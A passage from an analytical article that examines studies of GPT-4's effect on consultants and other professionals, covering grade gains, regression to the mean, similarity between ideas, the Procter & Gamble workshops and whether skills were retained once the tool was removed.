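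Answers the models wrote alone scored 0.51 points higher with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, however powerful their model was. People using AI improved the work of weak models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but lowered the grade when the model alone would have scored 5 or 6.

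Merali concludes that users limit how much they gain from a strong model. That is plausible, but some participants may not have used the model much. They rated their use of it at 3.6 out of 5 on average, and a better model wouldn't improve an answer that someone wrote mostly without it. The BCG consultants copied so much of GPT-4's output that their grades might have risen with a newer, better model.

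The same experiment found that each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. If that also held for work like the shoe task, later models would save more time than GPT-4 did in 2023, while the quality gain might have changed little.

### Did weaker consultants gain more?

In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues split the AI users into two halves by their grades on the assessment task, which was about a new drink. From that task to the shoe task, the average grade rose by 43% in the lower half and 17% in the upper half. These figures compare people with their own earlier scores on a different task and leave out the control group, so they don't show that GPT-4 helped the weaker consultants more than twice as much.

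This creates a problem called regression to the mean. A grade depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as a lenient grader or a good idea that came quickly. People who scored low on the drink task were, on average, unlucky as well as less skilled. Their bad luck wouldn't carry over to the next task, so they would tend to score higher even without AI. High scorers would tend to score lower for the same reason.

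In an invented example, every consultant is equally skilled and deserves a 4 on both tasks. By chance, half score 3.6 on the drink task and half score 4.4. Luck on the shoe task is unrelated to luck on the drink task, so both halves would average 4 on it without AI. GPT-4 raises everyone's shoe task score by 1.2 points.

| | Drink task, no AI | Shoe task, no AI | Shoe task with GPT-4 | Gain over own drink score | True gain from GPT-4 |
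|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 44% | 30% |
| Upper half | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 18% | 30% |

GPT-4 helps both halves equally here, yet the gains over the drink scores are close to the reported 43% and 17%. The reported pattern could therefore appear even if GPT-4 helped everyone equally. This doesn't prove that the real consultants all gained the same amount, because they did differ in skill.

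This effect could be large in the real grades. In the published paper's regressions, a consultant who scored one point higher than a colleague on the drink task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe task, so most of the gap between the halves had disappeared by the second task. The estimate pools people with and without AI, so GPT-4 may have closed some of the gap, but much of it would probably have closed without GPT-4.

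Another sign that the drink scores are a poor baseline is that the 43% and 17% gains average 30%, whereas the same working paper puts the gain over the control group at about 40%. People without GPT-4 probably got lower grades on the shoe task than on the drink task. That would make the 17% too low for two reasons, while the two errors would partly cancel out in the 43%.

The published paper still charts the AI users' drink and shoe grades for each half, but its text no longer gives the two percentages. Dell'Acqua and colleagues still conclude that the lower half gained most and that generative AI may be "a significant equalizer". A fairer test would compare each half of the AI users with the same half of the control group. The data exist because everyone did the drink task, but neither version includes this comparison in its main text.

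The AI groups' grades were more spread out than the control group's, which suggests that GPT-4 did not make the consultants more equal overall. According to the published paper, the standard deviation of the composite quality score was 0.45 in the control group, 0.52 in GPT + overview and 0.61 in GPT only. GPT-4 may have reduced existing differences in skill while adding new ones in how well people used it.

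Other studies give mixed evidence on who gains most from AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of customer support in which mainly the less skilled workers gained, and one of law exams in which weak students improved greatly while strong students did worse. But among small-business owners in Kenya, strong performers benefited from AI advice and weak ones tended to do worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also warn that when people can choose whether to use AI, early adopters are disproportionately men and people confident with technology. An experiment that gives GPT-4 to everyone in a group can't show how the gains would be distributed in a workplace where only some people use it.

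### Did the ideas become more alike?

In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how much different people's lists of shoe ideas overlapped. They used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns text into a list of 512 numbers (an embedding) representing its meaning. Ideas with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share no words. The researchers compared each person's ideas with those of everyone else in the same group and averaged the results. They did the same for the 100 sessions in which GPT-4 answered alone.

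The control group's ideas varied most, the AI users' ideas varied less, and GPT-4's own ideas varied least. (The appendix labels the 100 sessions "GPT Only", a name also used for a separate group of 129 consultants.) The extra variety in the AI users' lists, compared with GPT-4's, is the only direct evidence that the consultants added something to its output on the shoe task. They may have prompted it differently or mixed in ideas of their own.

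Overlap matters more to a firm than to any one consultant. If ten people each bring ten good ideas but the same five appear on every list, the firm has 55 ideas to choose from instead of 100. The working paper suggests restoring variety by using several AI models or doing some of the work without AI.

GPT-4 tends to phrase ideas in a similar way, so the encoder may have picked up some of that shared style along with the meaning. Average similarity also may not matter to a company, since it will develop only one or two of the shoes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that the best ideas might not have become more alike even if the full lists did. The main text of the published paper doesn't include this analysis or the one on retainment.

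### Real product problems at Procter & Gamble

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble tested whether GPT-4 also helps with real product development. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 791 professionals who attended one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. The company's staff worked on problems from their own business units, and senior managers were due to see the best proposals.

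The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. The four groups were 154 individuals without AI, 155 individuals with it, 115 pairs without it and 126 pairs with it. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Everyone with AI got an hour of training in how to use it.

Individuals with GPT-4 produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, researchers leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards commercial ones, while people with AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background.

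This makes it less likely that the quality gain at BCG depended on an invented company or on the habits of consultants. But it isn't a fully independent check, because it also used GPT-4 for early-stage product development, much like the shoe task, and four of the researchers (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Hila Lifshitz, Ethan Mollick and Karim Lakhani) had worked on the BCG study.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the benefit at Procter & Gamble mainly to better ideas rather than better choices among them. If the same was true at BCG, the consultants' judgment would have mattered most in questions like the second, where they had to pick one shoe and defend it.

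They also find that AI raised the quality of ideas without reducing the variation in outcomes. This is consistent with the working paper's result on similarity, because quality and content can vary separately. If ten people all submitted the same list of five good and five bad ideas, the ideas would vary a lot in quality, but no one would have an idea that the others lacked.

Gains may be smaller where a job involves more than writing and analysis. In Merali's experiment, AI raised grades by 0.82 points on writing and analysis tasks, but by only 0.27 on tasks that also required other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The second gain was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two gains. The participants had chatbots that could do little beyond producing text, so the result may not apply to AI agents that can operate the software.

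### What was left when the tool was gone

Nobody tested the shoe-task consultants afterwards without GPT-4. A later experiment at BCG, described by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave consultants work they didn't already know how to do and afterwards tested them without GPT-4. For the initial work, one group had ChatGPT with GPT-4 and learned how to use it for technical problems. The control group learned how to use ordinary online resources, such as the programming site Stack Overflow.

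*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the experiment took place in March and April 2024. Each consultant did two of three 90-minute data science tasks, covering coding, statistics and prediction. BCG and OpenAI designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong without human help. Of the 986 people who signed up, 487 finished both tasks, and dropout rates were similar in the two groups. The researchers also had 44 BCG data scientists do the tasks without AI and used their average as the benchmark.

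Consultants with ChatGPT beat the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. On coding, this narrowed the gap with the data scientists from 63 points to 14. Wiles and colleagues have better evidence on who gains most than the shoe task provides, because they had a control group at each level of experience. People with the least coding experience gained most on coding and statistics. On prediction, those already comfortable with coding gained 27 points, more than the overall average.

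Everyone then answered technical questions without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the people who had used it did better than the control group. In the earlier version of the paper, they made the stronger claim that people retained little to no knowledge. The newer wording fits the design better, since the test came after only two tasks and the control group had been practising on the same problems. Months of use might teach people more, or might leave them with less practice in solving problems themselves.

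This suggests that the gains on the shoe task depended on having GPT-4 available, and may not have carried over to work the consultants did without it. The task drew on skills they already had, so they had less to learn. The larger worry is about people who haven't built those skills yet. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn in the working paper that firms may stop giving junior staff the tasks AI does well, leaving them short of training.

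Wiles and colleagues also asked people to predict which problems ChatGPT could solve. After the experiment, those who had used it were more overconfident in its abilities and made worse predictions than the control group. This hardly mattered on the shoe task, because the researchers had picked work that suited GPT-4. In ordinary work, the consultants would have to judge for themselves which tasks suit it, and a few hours of using the tool seems to have made people worse at that.
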